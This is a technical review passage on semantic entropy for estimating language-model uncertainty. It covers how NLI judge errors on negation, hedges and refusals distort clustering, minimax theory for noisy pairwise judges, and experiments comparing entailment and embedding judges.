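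Their averages hide large differences between models. These are the results for a selection of the models, across all the types of inference and only for questions without a negation:

| Model | Accepts valid inferences | Rejects invalid inferences |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 98.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.2% | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.4% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.1% | 88.7% |
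| Qwen3 4B | 46.7% | 98.6% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 99.7% | 3.0% |

Qwen3 0.6B answers yes to nearly everything, so as a judge it would probably merge most answers. Qwen3 4B tends to answer no. If it accepted 46.7% of valid entailments in each direction, independently, it would match only 22% of pairs with the same meaning. It would surely do better on ordinary paraphrases, which are easier than inferences about probability, but a bias towards no still matters more when a pair must be accepted in both directions. The judge in *VISTA* is also a Qwen3 4B model.

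### Whether "Paris" and "it may be Paris" belong together

Suppose seven answers are "Paris" and three are "it may be Paris". The plain answer entails the hedged one, since whatever is true is also possible, but the hedged answer doesn't entail the plain one, since it allows for other cities. With a perfect judge, the strict rule therefore gives two clusters and an entropy of 0.611, while the relaxed rule gives one cluster and an entropy of 0. A judge that ignores the hedge wrongly merges the two clusters under the strict rule, which also gives an entropy of 0.

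The split is arguably an error, because users want to know whether the model gives different answers, and here it names the same city every time. A grader would probably mark all ten answers correct. Yet the entropy of 0.611 makes the question look almost as uncertain as one where the model answers Paris half the time and Lyon the other half.

The opposing argument is that the hedge carries information. If three in ten sampled answers are "it may be Paris", they indicate some doubt, and an uncertainty score should arguably reflect it. The strict rule also follows its definition when it separates hedged from unhedged answers, because the two are not true in the same circumstances.

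But entropy is a poor measure of this doubt. If all ten answers were "it may be Paris", they would form one cluster and the entropy would be 0, although the model hedged every time. Entropy is highest when half the answers are hedged and falls as hedging becomes more common, so it measures how inconsistently the model hedges rather than how often. Counting the hedges and then removing them before clustering would preserve information about both how often the model hedges and how much its answers differ.

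The relaxed rule does not solve the problem for every hedge. "He worked all night" does not entail "he allegedly worked all night", because there may have been no allegation. Neither sentence entails the other, so both rules keep them apart. The relaxed rule also merges too much when a hedged answer names two candidates. If "Paris or Lyon" comes first, "Paris" and "Lyon" end up in the same cluster, just as two contradictory dates did with "1998".

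Farquhar and colleagues reduced hedging in the biography experiment by asking for as few words as possible. GPT-4 otherwise tended to give answers that they describe as "long, convoluted and highly hedged".

### Rewording without a change of meaning

Sampled answers are often rewordings of each other, so a judge needs to give the same verdict whatever the wording. In *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning*, Arakelyan (2024) used a language model to reword the second sentence of NLI pairs without changing its meaning, then checked whether classifiers, including DeBERTa models of several sizes, kept the same label. Some rewordings changed the label, and he considers the inconsistencies significant. In clustering, if the judge separates one of ten equivalent answers from the rest because of its wording, the entropy rises from 0 to 0.33.

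The text around an answer can have a larger effect. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* put each answer into a template of the form "Question: ... Answer: ..." before passing it to the classifier, to make short answers clearer. The template lowered the entailment probabilities even for nearly identical answers, so the entropy was too high. The paper attributes this to the difference between the template and the ordinary sentences in MNLI, and its system now leaves the template off by default. Judges based on DeBERTa often receive the question too, but Kuhn and colleagues and Farquhar and colleagues simply joined it to the answer, which may cause less trouble. Turning "Paris" into "The capital of France is Paris" would supply the same information in a form closer to the training data.

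The same developers found high entropy for another reason when they asked for the capital of Australia. Several answers correctly named Canberra but added invented details about its region or history. The classifier was right to separate them, because a short answer does not entail the extra claims, and the entropy was close to its maximum. To fix this, they extracted a brief answer from each response and clustered those instead.

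### Refusals

If a model declines to answer in all ten samples, using similar words each time, the responses form one cluster and the entropy is 0. In one sense this is correct, since the model consistently gives no answer. But a system that treats low entropy as a sign of reliability would wrongly classify the refusals as reliable answers.

Refusals do not always cluster together. "Unknown" suggests that nobody knows the answer, while "not available" means only that the information is not at hand. Longer refusals differ more. "The text doesn't mention her birthplace" and "I have no reliable records about this person" give different reasons, and neither entails the other. A judge that correctly applies the strict rule will separate them, although most people would treat both as "I don't know".

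In the biography experiment, GPT-4 often declined to answer, which Farquhar and colleagues had not commonly seen with LLaMA 2, Falcon or Mistral. They therefore set the uncertainty to its maximum when more than half of the answers to a question contain "not available", "not provided", "unknown" or "unclear". Each question has four texts (the original claim and three new answers), so the maximum is log 4, or 1.39.

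| New answers | Entropy without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Two matching refusals and one answer that agrees with the claim | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Three matching refusals | 0.56 | 1.39 |
| Three refusals that the judge separates | 1.39 | 1.39 |

This table assumes that "more than half" refers to the three new answers. If the original claim is also counted, the rule does not apply to the first row. Without the rule, a third matching refusal would lower the entropy, even though it gives more reason to doubt the claim. The rule makes sense for biographies, where the purpose is to check a claim that GPT-4 has already made. If GPT-4 cannot repeat the claim when asked directly, there is reason to doubt it.

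The four strings are a crude test for refusals. They miss "I don't know", "not specified" and "no information", and they match some real answers. Joy Division's first album is *Unknown Pleasures*, so ten correct answers to a question asking for its title would trigger the rule. The rule also makes the entropy jump suddenly. With ten answers, five matching refusals and five answers of "Leeds" would have an entropy of 0.69, while six refusals and four answers of "Leeds" would get the maximum of 2.30.

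If refusals should count as uncertainty, a judge that wrongly puts them in separate groups does less harm than most other judging errors, because the extra groups raise the entropy, as counting refusals as uncertainty would. The error could still mislead a system that needs to distinguish a model that refuses consistently from one that invents a different answer each time.

### How often these cases occur

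Challenge sets show which kinds of cases a judge gets wrong, but not how often those cases occur among sampled answers. Rezaei and Blanco cite an estimate that about a quarter of English sentences contain a negation. The share is probably much lower for trivia answers, which are mostly names, dates and places. If 1% of pairs depended on a negation and the judge got half of them wrong, its overall accuracy would fall by half a percentage point. On a set of yes-or-no questions, however, nearly every real disagreement is between an assertion and a denial, so the same weakness could make the score useless.

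Few researchers have counted errors in clusters of real answers. *Anchor and Check* reports an audit of 200 pairs that a small NLI model had merged, in which 8% of the merges were clearly wrong. The true rate is probably between 5% and 13%. The audit covered only merged pairs, so it could not detect false splits, and the paper does not break down the errors by cause. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an audit by Lamb and colleagues of how a prompted judge clustered answers to short factual questions. Clustering accuracy was about 94%, and the most common errors were false splits between wordy refusals.

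Refusals may therefore deserve more attention than negation or hedging on short factual questions. A researcher could check this on a new set of questions by searching the sampled answers for all three and labeling a few hundred of the affected pairs by hand.

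## What statistical theory says about a noisy judge

Given a judge's error rates, which can be measured against human labels, statistical theory describes how accurately any method could estimate the entropy from the judge's verdicts. Most of the relevant theorems come from a few closely related papers published in late 2026. These theorems cover judges far weaker than the ones researchers use, but they still show which kinds of error are hard to correct for.

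### The noisy-judge model

A language model gives $n$ answers to a question. Each answer has a hidden meaning, drawn at random from at most $K$ possible meanings with unknown probabilities. The judge compares every pair of answers and labels the pair equivalent with probability $q$ if their meanings differ and $q + \Delta$ if they match. Its errors on different pairs are independent.

The false-merge rate is therefore $q$, and the false-split rate is $1 - q - \Delta$. A judge that guesses has $\Delta = 0$, and a perfect judge has $q = 0$ and $\Delta = 1$. The earlier calculations about random errors used a judge that matches 95% of same-meaning pairs and 2% of other pairs, so $q = 0.02$ and $\Delta = 0.93$.

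The papers assume that whoever estimates the entropy knows $q$ and $\Delta$ exactly, but not which verdicts are wrong. In practice, a researcher would have to estimate both numbers from labeled pairs.

The theorems concern the minimax risk, which is the smallest worst-case error that any method of estimating entropy can achieve. A method's worst-case error is its average squared error under whichever probabilities of the meanings make that error largest. The theorems give the minimax risk only up to an unknown constant factor, so they show how it changes with $n$ and $\Delta$ but not how large it is for a particular sample.

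### Estimating entropy without recovering the meanings

In these papers, a judge is weak if $n\Delta^2$ is close to zero. Each answer takes part in $n-1$ verdicts. If an answer shares its meaning with many others, its expected number of matches rises by an amount proportional to $n\Delta$, but chance makes the actual number vary by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{n}$. When $n\Delta^2$ is small, this variation hides the increase. With up to three meanings, no method can then identify an answer's meaning much more reliably than always guessing the most common one.

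It may still be possible to estimate the entropy, because entropy depends only on how common each meaning is. Pollsters use the same principle when they ask people to randomize their replies to an embarrassing question, which lets them estimate how many people would say yes without learning any one person's true answer.

Yu and Liu (2026), in *Rarity Determines Minimax Rates of Semantic Entropy from Weak Pairwise Judgments*, do this without forming clusters. They replace each verdict $A$, which is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, with a corrected verdict:

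$$X = \frac{A - q}{\Delta}.$$

The corrected verdict averages 1 for pairs with the same meaning and 0 for other pairs. Its average over all pairs therefore estimates $P_2$, the probability that two random answers share a meaning. For three answers, the product of the corrected verdict on the first and second and the corrected verdict on the second and third estimates $P_3$, the probability that all three share a meaning.

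If the meanings have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, then $P_2$ is 0.46 and $P_3$ is 0.244. Only one set of three probabilities that sums to one gives these values, so $P_2$ and $P_3$ determine the entropy, which is 0.90.

The estimate of $P_3$ is the less precise of the two, and its variance is of order $1/N_3$, where

$$N_3 = n^3\Delta^4.$$

There are about $n^3$ ordered triples of answers, and dividing each of two verdicts by $\Delta$ multiplies the variance of their product by $1/\Delta^4$. For three meanings, the minimax risk is of order $N_3^{-1/2}$, or of constant order if $N_3$ does not grow.

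The papers consider a judge that gets weaker as the sample grows, with $\Delta = n^{-\gamma}$. Then $N_3 = n^{3-4\gamma}$, which grows only if $\gamma$ is below 3/4. This value is the consistency threshold, meaning that some method has a worst-case error that tends to zero as $n$ increases if and only if $\gamma < 3/4$. The judge is weak once $\gamma$ exceeds 1/2, so for $\gamma$ between 1/2 and 3/4 the entropy can be estimated even though the individual meanings cannot be recovered.

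Suppose there are 10,000 answers, which form about 50 million pairs, and the judge matches 30.4% of same-meaning pairs and 30% of the others. Then $\Delta$ is 0.004, $n\Delta^2$ is 0.16 and $N_3$ is 256. Although each verdict is nearly worthless on its own, the squared error using all the pairs is of order 0.06, which would be an error of about 0.25 in the entropy if the unknown constant were 1.

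More possible meanings make the problem harder. With $K$ meanings, $n^K\Delta^{2K-2}$ replaces $N_3$, and the threshold becomes $K/(2K-2)$. This is 2/3 for four meanings and 5/8 for five, and it approaches 1/2 as $K$ grows.

### Why rare meanings are the hardest case

With uniform errors, the worst case is a model that nearly always gives one meaning and occasionally gives others. Rare meanings contribute noticeably to the entropy but hardly affect how often answers agree. These two distributions have the same $P_2$:

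| Probabilities of the meanings | $P_3$ | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.980, 0.010, 0.010 | 0.9412 | 0.112 |
| 0.980, 0.020, 0 | 0.9409 | 0.098 |

(The second row is rounded; the exact values are 0.9799 and 0.0201.) To tell them apart, a method has to measure $P_3$ to within about 0.0003. If the meanings had probabilities near 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 instead, the same change in $P_3$ would alter the entropy by about 0.0006, less than a twentieth as much.

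Yu and Liu prove that the number of meanings that can be rare determines how fast the error falls. With three possible meanings, the minimax risk is of order $1/N_3$ if none is rare, slightly larger if one may be rare, and of order $N_3^{-1/2}$ if two may be rare. The consistency threshold is 3/4 in all three cases. Their method achieves the best rate in each case without knowing how many meanings are rare.

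A confident model has this kind of distribution, so the theory suggests that a noisy judge makes it particularly hard to distinguish complete certainty from near certainty using semantic entropy.

### Sensitivity that depends on the meaning

A real judge's error rate varies with the meaning of the answers. For example, it may match short names reliably but split wordy refusals that mean the same thing. In *Meaning-Dependent Judge Sensitivity Changes the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy*, Yu and Liu (2026) assume that the judge matches two answers that both have meaning $c$ with probability $q + \Delta w_c$, where $w_c$ is the judge's sensitivity to that meaning. The false-merge rate is still $q$ for every pair of different meanings.

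For three meanings and almost any set of unequal sensitivities, the minimax risk rises to order $N_5^{-1/5}$, where $N_5 = n^5\Delta^8$, and the threshold falls from 3/4 to 5/8. For $K$ meanings, the threshold is the same as for a uniform judge with $2K-1$ meanings. This holds even if the sensitivities are known exactly and none is lower than the uniform judge's, so a judge that is better at recognizing some meanings can make the entropy harder to estimate.

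The same correction works for every pair when the judge's errors are uniform, but when its sensitivity is uneven, the right correction for a match depends on the meaning of the two answers, which is unknown and which the verdicts do not directly provide. Discarding some of the matches between answers with better-recognized meanings at random would make the judge uniform again, but identifying those matches would require already knowing the meanings.

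An example from the paper has sensitivities of 1, 2 and 4. These two distributions, calculated from its formula, are very hard to tell apart:

| Meaning | Sensitivity | First distribution | Second distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 51% | 63% |
| B | 2 | 45% | 13% |
| C | 4 | 4% | 24% |
| Entropy | | 0.838 | 0.896 |

Meaning B is much rarer in the second distribution, which reduces the number of matches, but meaning C is more common and the judge recognizes it easily. The two effects cancel exactly in the averages for two, three and four answers. The distributions first differ in an average over five answers, by only about 0.002. Triangles of verdicts, in which three answers are all compared with each other, add some information, but too little to change the rate when the judge is weak.

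All three meanings are fairly common near the hardest distributions for this judge, so avoiding rare meanings does not help. The theorem is less informative when the sensitivities are almost equal, because its unknown constants depend on the sensitivities. It does not show that a tiny difference in sensitivity would suddenly increase the error in a fixed sample.

### False merges that depend on the pair

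A judge can also confuse some pairs of meanings, such as an assertion and its denial, more often than others. *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies three meanings, giving each pair its own false-merge rate and allowing the sensitivities to vary too. For a broad class of such judges, the risk is of order $N_4^{-1/3}$, where $N_4 = n^4\Delta^6$, once there are enough answers. The threshold is 2/3 for some judges in the class and 5/8 for others. A further theorem covers judges that are equally sensitive to every meaning and vary only in their false-merge rates.

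The lower threshold applies when two very different distributions produce identical averages for up to four answers. For one judge in the paper, a distribution with probabilities of about 0.01, 0.71 and 0.27 and an entropy of 0.654 matches another with probabilities of about 0.16, 0.01 and 0.83 and an entropy of 0.483. Only averages over five answers can separate them, so no method is consistent unless $N_5$ grows. Liu and colleagues found such pairs for 125 of the 168 judges they examined that met their conditions. These judges were randomly generated tables of error rates, so the proportion may be different for real judges.

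The table below compares the results for three meanings, with 10,000 answers and $\Delta = 0.004$ as before. It sets the unknown constants to 1, so the numbers indicate only the order of magnitude.

| Type of judge | Order of squared error | Value in the example | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | $1/n$ | 0.0001 | None |
| Uniform errors | $N_3^{-1/2}$ | 0.06 | 3/4 |
| False merges depend on the pair | $N_4^{-1/3}$ | 0.29 | 2/3 or 5/8 |
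| Only sensitivity depends on the meaning | $N_5^{-1/5}$ | 0.69 | 5/8 |

The entropy of three meanings lies between 0 and 1.10, so always guessing 0.55 gives a squared error of at most 0.30. Compared with that guess, 10,000 answers would be useful with the uniform judge but nearly useless with either uneven judge.

The more general kind of unevenness has the faster rate because different false-merge rates give each meaning its own pattern of confusion with the others, which helps to distinguish the meanings. That information is missing if only the sensitivities vary.

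### Clustering first and computing entropy afterwards

*A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models* (Yi Liu, 2025) gives an earlier result for the more familiar approach of forming clusters and then computing their entropy. It uses the same model with uniform errors. The method collects verdicts on all pairs and applies spectral clustering, which groups texts by their overall pattern of matches. Two texts with the same meaning usually match many of the same other texts, so the method can group them even if the judge wrongly separated them. The method needs the number of clusters in advance or a separate procedure to estimate it.

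Yi Liu proves that the result approaches the true entropy as the number of texts grows, provided the judge's error rates stay fixed and no cluster is too small. The proof relies on Lei and Rinaldo's *Consistency of Spectral Clustering in Stochastic Block Models* (2013), which shows when this kind of clustering recovers hidden groups from noisy links. If the method misplaces only a tiny fraction of the texts, the cluster shares are nearly right, and so is the entropy. The guarantee therefore doesn't extend to the weak judges in the 2026 papers, for which no method can recover the clusters.

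As printed, one of the theorems requires a probability to be at least $\log n$, which is impossible for three or more texts. The condition was probably meant to apply to the average number of links per text.

Yi Liu also tested the method on sentences that list a man's hobbies in different orders. Two sentences mean the same if they list the same hobbies. Each test used 30, 50 or 70 sentences in two or three groups. The table gives the judges' measured match rates and the range of average errors in the entropy. The last column, which is not from the paper, is $n\Delta^2$ for a sample of ten answers.

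| Judge | Same meaning, matched | Different meaning, matched | Average entropy error | $n\Delta^2$ for ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 96% | 15% | 0.00–0.05 | 6.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87% | 7% | 0.00–0.06 | 6.4 |
| Phi-3.5 | 67% | 1% | 0.00–0.08 | 4.5 |
| Cohere Command R | 61% | 5% | 0.00–0.06 | 3.0 |
| Ministral 3B | 99% | 77% | 0.13–0.27 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.2 | 17% | 0% | 0.26–0.49 | 0.3 |

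The errors were usually small when the two match rates differed by more than 40 percentage points and mostly large when they differed by less. The theory does not predict this sharp change. Cohere's model did well even though it missed 39% of same-meaning pairs, a miss rate that would make greedy clustering very inaccurate. Using all the verdicts can therefore compensate for many random errors, at least with 30 or more texts and a known number of clusters.

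Llama's result is worse than the model predicts. With 70 sentences in two equal groups, each sentence would have about six links, nearly all of them correct. If Llama's errors were independent, that should be enough to separate the groups almost perfectly, but the average error was 0.26. Llama's errors were probably correlated, or the clustering method handled such sparse links badly.

### Ten answers and a judge that is usually right

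The weak-judge theorems apply to conditions far from ordinary use. With ten answers, $n\Delta^2$ is below 1 only if the match rates for same-meaning and different-meaning pairs differ by less than 32 percentage points. A judge that is right on most pairs of both kinds will normally have a larger gap. For the judge with rates of 95% and 2%, $n\Delta^2$ is 8.6. The thresholds describe judges that get weaker as the sample grows, so they are not minimum accuracy requirements. Any judge with a fixed positive $\Delta$ allows consistent estimation if its errors fit the model.

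The lower bounds on the error also assume that $q$ is bounded away from zero, but many judges rarely merge different meanings. A match from such a judge is strong evidence that two answers mean the same thing, which makes the problem easier than the formulas in $n$ and $\Delta$ imply.

With a good judge, sampling only ten answers usually adds more error than the judge's random mistakes do. If the meanings have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the judge has GPT-3.5 Turbo's rates from the table, the corrected estimate of $P_2$ has a standard deviation of about 0.13 from sampling and 0.055 from judging errors, or 0.14 in total. With Ministral's rates, judging errors alone would contribute 0.21.

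The general guarantees help little at this sample size. Yi Liu proves a bound on the difference between the estimated and true entropy. With ten answers and two equally common meanings, the bound's sampling-error term alone is 2.3. The entropy of two meanings cannot exceed 0.69, so the bound rules out nothing. The sampling-error term stays above 0.69 until there are about 200 answers.

The guarantees also don't cover the greedy procedure that most researchers use. Suppose all answers have the same meaning and the judge matches 95% of pairs. Greedy clustering puts about 95% of the answers in the first cluster, 95% of the rest in the second, and so on. As the number of answers grows, its entropy approaches 0.21, although the correct value is zero. Yu and Liu's method would approach zero, because the corrected verdicts average 1 in this example. More sampling therefore removes the effect of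 random judging errors only if the method accounts for them.

The error rates are also hard to measure. A researcher can estimate an overall $q$ and $\Delta$ from a few hundred labeled pairs, but the uneven models need separate rates for each meaning or pair of meanings. The meanings change with every question, so measuring these rates would usually require labeling the same answers that the judge is supposed to group. The theorems give slower convergence rates even when the error rates are known, and estimation cannot be easier when they are unknown. Liu and colleagues do not analyze how mistakes in the assumed error rates would affect the result.

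Independence between the judge's errors is the least realistic assumption, because sampled answers often repeat the same wordings and an error on negation can affect a whole question. Suppose a judge is perfect except that it ignores "not" on one question in ten, and each question has five answers that assert a claim and five that deny it. Its false-merge rate averages 10% over all questions, the same as for a judge that wrongly merges each assertion-denial pair independently with 10% probability.

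Correcting for that rate makes the estimate right on average but wrong for every question. The true share of pairs that agree is 0.44. On nine questions in ten, the corrected estimate is 0.38. On the tenth, the judge merges all ten answers, so the estimate is 1 and the model appears completely certain.

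## Experiments that replace the judge

Researchers can test the judge's effect by clustering the same sampled answers with two different judges and comparing the results. Unlike a theoretical analysis, this doesn't require assumptions about the judges' errors. Researchers usually report the effect on AUROC, which measures how well the uncertainty scores rank wrong answers above right ones. They less often report the number of clusters or the average entropy, although changing the judge can affect these much more.

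### Different judges for the same answers

Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 as the entailment judge for sentence-length answers. They tested these answers with 400 questions from each of five datasets and ten samples per question. For biographies, they used DeBERTa because it gave the highest AUROC on the training data.

These choices do not show that DeBERTa is generally better for biographies. Between the two tasks, the answering model changed from several open models to GPT-4, the number of texts per question fell from ten to four, and DeBERTa was used with the relaxed rule. The biography dataset also has only 150 claims, 45 of them false, so an AUROC near 0.75 would have a standard error of about 0.05 even if it were computed on every claim. Two judges tested on the same claims share much of that error, but a small difference between their scores could still be due to chance.

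Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, kept the answers fixed and changed only the judge. Llama 3 8B Instruct gave ten answers to each question, with 2,500 questions drawn from each of TriviaQA, BioASQ, Natural Questions and SQuAD. They computed discrete semantic entropy with DeBERTa as judge, and again with Llama 3 70B Instruct. To train the 8B model to abstain, they paired each question whose entropy exceeded a threshold with "I don't know the answer", and every other question with the model's own answer.

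They chose the threshold separately for each judge from nine values between 0.25 and 2.25, picking the one that best balanced accuracy against the number of questions answered. With ten answers, the lowest possible entropy above zero is 0.33, for clusters of nine and one, so at a threshold of 0.25 a single stray answer is enough to mark a question as unknown. At 2.25, a question is marked only if all ten answers are in different clusters. A judge that makes more false splits needs a higher threshold to mark the same questions, and choosing the threshold separately compensates for this. The performance of the two trained models is therefore weak evidence of how much the entropies differed.

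*SeSE* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four judges on long answers. Its score, semantic structural entropy, comes from a graph of entailments rather than from clusters. For each lesser-known Wikipedia subject in the test, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a main answer and ten further answers. GPT-5-mini split the main answer into claims, and the judge decided whether each of the other answers supported each claim. GPT-5 was not notably better as a judge than GPT-5-mini. DeBERTa and BERTScore, which compares texts by the similarity of their word embeddings, performed poorly.

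This result covers one model, one dataset and a score other than semantic entropy. It is compatible with DeBERTa's good result on biographies because the tasks differed. On biographies, DeBERTa compared a single claim with answers of a few words, whereas here it had to find support for a claim in a whole paragraph, an input quite unlike the sentence pairs it was trained on.

### Embeddings in place of entailment

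Gautam and colleagues compared two ways of grouping answers to questions about medical images. One used a large DeBERTa model as the entailment judge, and the other linked answers whose embeddings were similar enough. Three models answered 451 questions from the radiology dataset VQA-RAD and 500 from KvasirVQA-x1, which covers images of the digestive tract. For each question, a model gave ten sampled answers about the original image and ten about distorted versions of it. Four prompts asked for answers of different lengths, from a bare label to a full sentence. For each prompt, Gautam and colleagues ran both groupings with and without the question. The table shows the AUROC of semantic entropy, averaged over the resulting eight combinations.

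| Model | Dataset | Entailment | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | VQA-RAD | 0.741 | 0.705 |
| LLaVA-Med | KvasirVQA-x1 | 0.775 | 0.677 |
| Med-Gemma | VQA-RAD | 0.676 | 0.670 |
| Med-Gemma | KvasirVQA-x1 | 0.622 | 0.626 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | VQA-RAD | 0.744 | 0.692 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | KvasirVQA-x1 | 0.820 | 0.820 |

The individual comparisons varied more than the averages. Across all 48, switching from entailment to embeddings changed AUROC by between −0.143 and +0.121, with a median absolute change of 0.037. Entailment did better in 35 of the 48, including all 12 in which the models answered in one sentence. Embeddings did better in 7 of the 12 with bare labels. Entailment's lead is more convincing because the researchers tuned the similarity threshold for embeddings to maximize AUROC but used DeBERTa without tuning.

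The experiment also isolates the effect of giving the entailment judge the question. Adding the question raised the AUROC of semantic entropy in 12 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in the other 12, and the change was less than 0.02 in 18 of the 24. Embeddings were more sensitive. For Qwen2.5-VL's bare labels on VQA-RAD, adding the question reduced AUROC from 0.778 to 0.651, so a judge's input can matter as much as the choice of judge.

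Embeddings did better in an experiment on short factual answers by Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*. They replaced DeBERTa with k-medoids, an algorithm that builds each cluster around one of the actual answers, and sampled ten answers per question. These are the AUROCs for two of their four models:

| Dataset | Falcon-7B, DeBERTa | Falcon-7B, embeddings | LLaMA 2 7B, DeBERTa | LLaMA 2 7B, embeddings |
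|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.791 | 0.796 | 0.784 | 0.801 |
| SQuAD | 0.665 | 0.671 | 0.785 | 0.778 |
| Natural Questions | 0.716 | 0.733 | 0.775 | 0.785 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic problems) | 0.698 | 0.694 | 0.878 | 0.868 |
| BioASQ | 0.831 | 0.834 | 0.852 | 0.858 |

Replacing entailment with embeddings changes AUROC by at most 0.017, with an average gain of 0.004. The reported uncertainty of each AUROC is larger, between 0.02 and 0.04. These results support Raveendran and colleagues' conclusion that embeddings can replace entailment with little loss. Their evidence that embeddings are better is weaker. The embedding method beat the entailment method in most of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, but the researchers tuned two of its settings by AUROC for each combination.

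AUROC probably changed less here than in the medical experiment because the prompt asked for answers "as briefly as possible". Short answers to factual questions often use the same words, so any sensible method will group them together. *Anchor and Check* found a similarly modest effect when a small NLI model replaced exact matching.

### Why a cut-off can fail when AUROC does not change

Two judges can have the same AUROC and very different entropies, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a model answers six questions, and two judges each cluster ten sampled answers per question. Judge B splits the answers more finely than judge A:

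| Model's main answer | Judge A's clusters | Entropy | Judge B's clusters | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 10 | 0 | 9, 1 | 0.33 |
| Right | 9, 1 | 0.33 | 8, 1, 1 | 0.64 |
| Wrong | 8, 2 | 0.50 | 6, 2, 2 | 0.95 |
| Right | 7, 3 | 0.61 | 5, 3, 2 | 1.03 |
| Wrong | 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.28 |
| Wrong | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.28 | 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.70 |

Switching to judge B raises the average number of clusters from 2.3 to 3.5 and the average entropy from 0.60 to 0.99. But the questions stay in the same order, so AUROC is 0.89 with either judge, meaning that the wrong answer has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs of a wrong and a right answer.

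Suppose a system declines to answer when the entropy exceeds 0.7. With judge A, it answers four questions and gets three right. With judge B, it answers only two. It avoids one more error but also withholds a correct answer, and it declines two-thirds of the questions instead of one-third. Raising the cut-off to 1.1 would restore the original decisions, but the system's operator could not tell from the AUROC that the old cut-off no longer works.

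Judges' measured error rates suggest that such shifts could be large in practice. In Yi Liu's experiment with lists of hobbies, Jamba 1.5 Mini matched 96% of same-meaning pairs and GPT-3.5 Turbo matched 87%. If each model judged ten differently worded answers with the same meaning, using greedy clustering and making independent errors, the average entropy would be about 0.11 with Jamba and 0.31 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, although the correct value is zero. A system with an entropy cut-off of 0.3 would decline to answer 31% of these questions with Jamba and 71% with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The figures would differ for other kinds of answers, but a nine-point difference in match rate is not unusual.

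The operator can avoid this problem by setting the cut-off by rank, for example to decline the most uncertain third of questions. After a change of judge, the operator would recompute the entropies for a batch of typical questions and find the new cut-off, without needing to know the correct answers. R-Tuning-U, an earlier training method that Tjandra and colleagues compare with theirs, similarly teaches a model to decline the most uncertain half of its training questions. A rank-based rule fixes how many questions the system declines, but not how many errors it makes. To control the error rate, the operator has to test the system on questions with known answers, and repeat the test for every new judge.

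A change of judge can also lower AUROC by creating ties. Ten answers allow only 42 combinations of cluster sizes, so many questions have the same discrete entropy. A judge that merges answers too readily gives many questions an entropy of zero. AUROC counts a tie between a right and a wrong answer as half a success, so it can fall even if the new judge never reverses the order of two questions.

### When a new judge changes which method wins

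Researchers often use AUROC to decide which uncertainty method is best. A change of judge can alter the result if it affects some methods more than others. The medical experiment by Gautam and colleagues provides a direct test, because they computed three scores from the same clusters. The first is semantic entropy. The second, RadFlag, is the share of sampled answers that fall outside the cluster of the model's main answer. The third, vision-amplified semantic entropy (VASE), also takes into account how the clusters change when the image is distorted:

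$$VASE = H\big(\text{softmax}(2p - p')\big),$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the cluster probabilities for the original and distorted images, $H$ is entropy, and softmax turns any list of numbers into probabilities that sum to one.

When Qwen2.5-VL gave bare labels on VQA-RAD and both groupings included the question, the order of the three scores reversed completely:

| Grouping | Semantic entropy | RadFlag | VASE |
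|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.772 | 0.757 | 0.750 |
| Embeddings | 0.651 | 0.654 | 0.666 |

The same reversal occurred for LLaVA-Med. A different score became the best of the three in 17 of the 48 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and input, including 14 of the 16 combinations for LLaVA-Med. For Med-Gemma, VASE was best in all 16 combinations with both groupings.

Most of these reversals are too small to be strong evidence. Gautam and colleagues treat differences of 0.01 to 0.02 as possible noise, and in all 17 cases the old and new winners differed by 0.02 or less under at least one of the two groupings. The experiment also replaced the entailment judge with embeddings rather than with another entailment judge. It therefore shows that the grouping can change which method wins when scores are close, but gives little reason to expect a new entailment judge to overturn a large lead.

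Larger reversals could plausibly occur because the scores respond differently to false splits. Suppose ten answers to one question have the same meaning, but the judge wrongly puts two of them in separate clusters. For another question, the answers are evenly divided between two meanings. The table assumes that distorting the image changes nothing and that each cluster's probability is its share of the answers. The main answer belongs to the largest cluster, or to either one if they are equal.

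| Answers | Judge's clusters | Semantic entropy | RadFlag | VASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One meaning, judged correctly | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One meaning, two false splits | 8, 1, 1 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 1.04 |
| Two meanings, judged correctly | 5, 5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Semantic entropy and RadFlag still give the highest score to the question with a real disagreement. VASE instead gives it to the question with two false splits, because softmax makes the probabilities more equal, which gives small clusters more weight. A judge that often splits off single answers could therefore harm VASE more than the other two methods.

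Comparing two methods that use different groupings can also produce a large but misleading gap. For LLaVA-Med's short phrases on KvasirVQA-x1, without the question, semantic entropy scored 0.797 and VASE 0.786 when both used entailment. When both used embeddings, they scored 0.654 and 0.659. A paper that compared semantic entropy using entailment with VASE using embeddings would report a lead of 0.138 for semantic entropy, nearly all of it due to the grouping.

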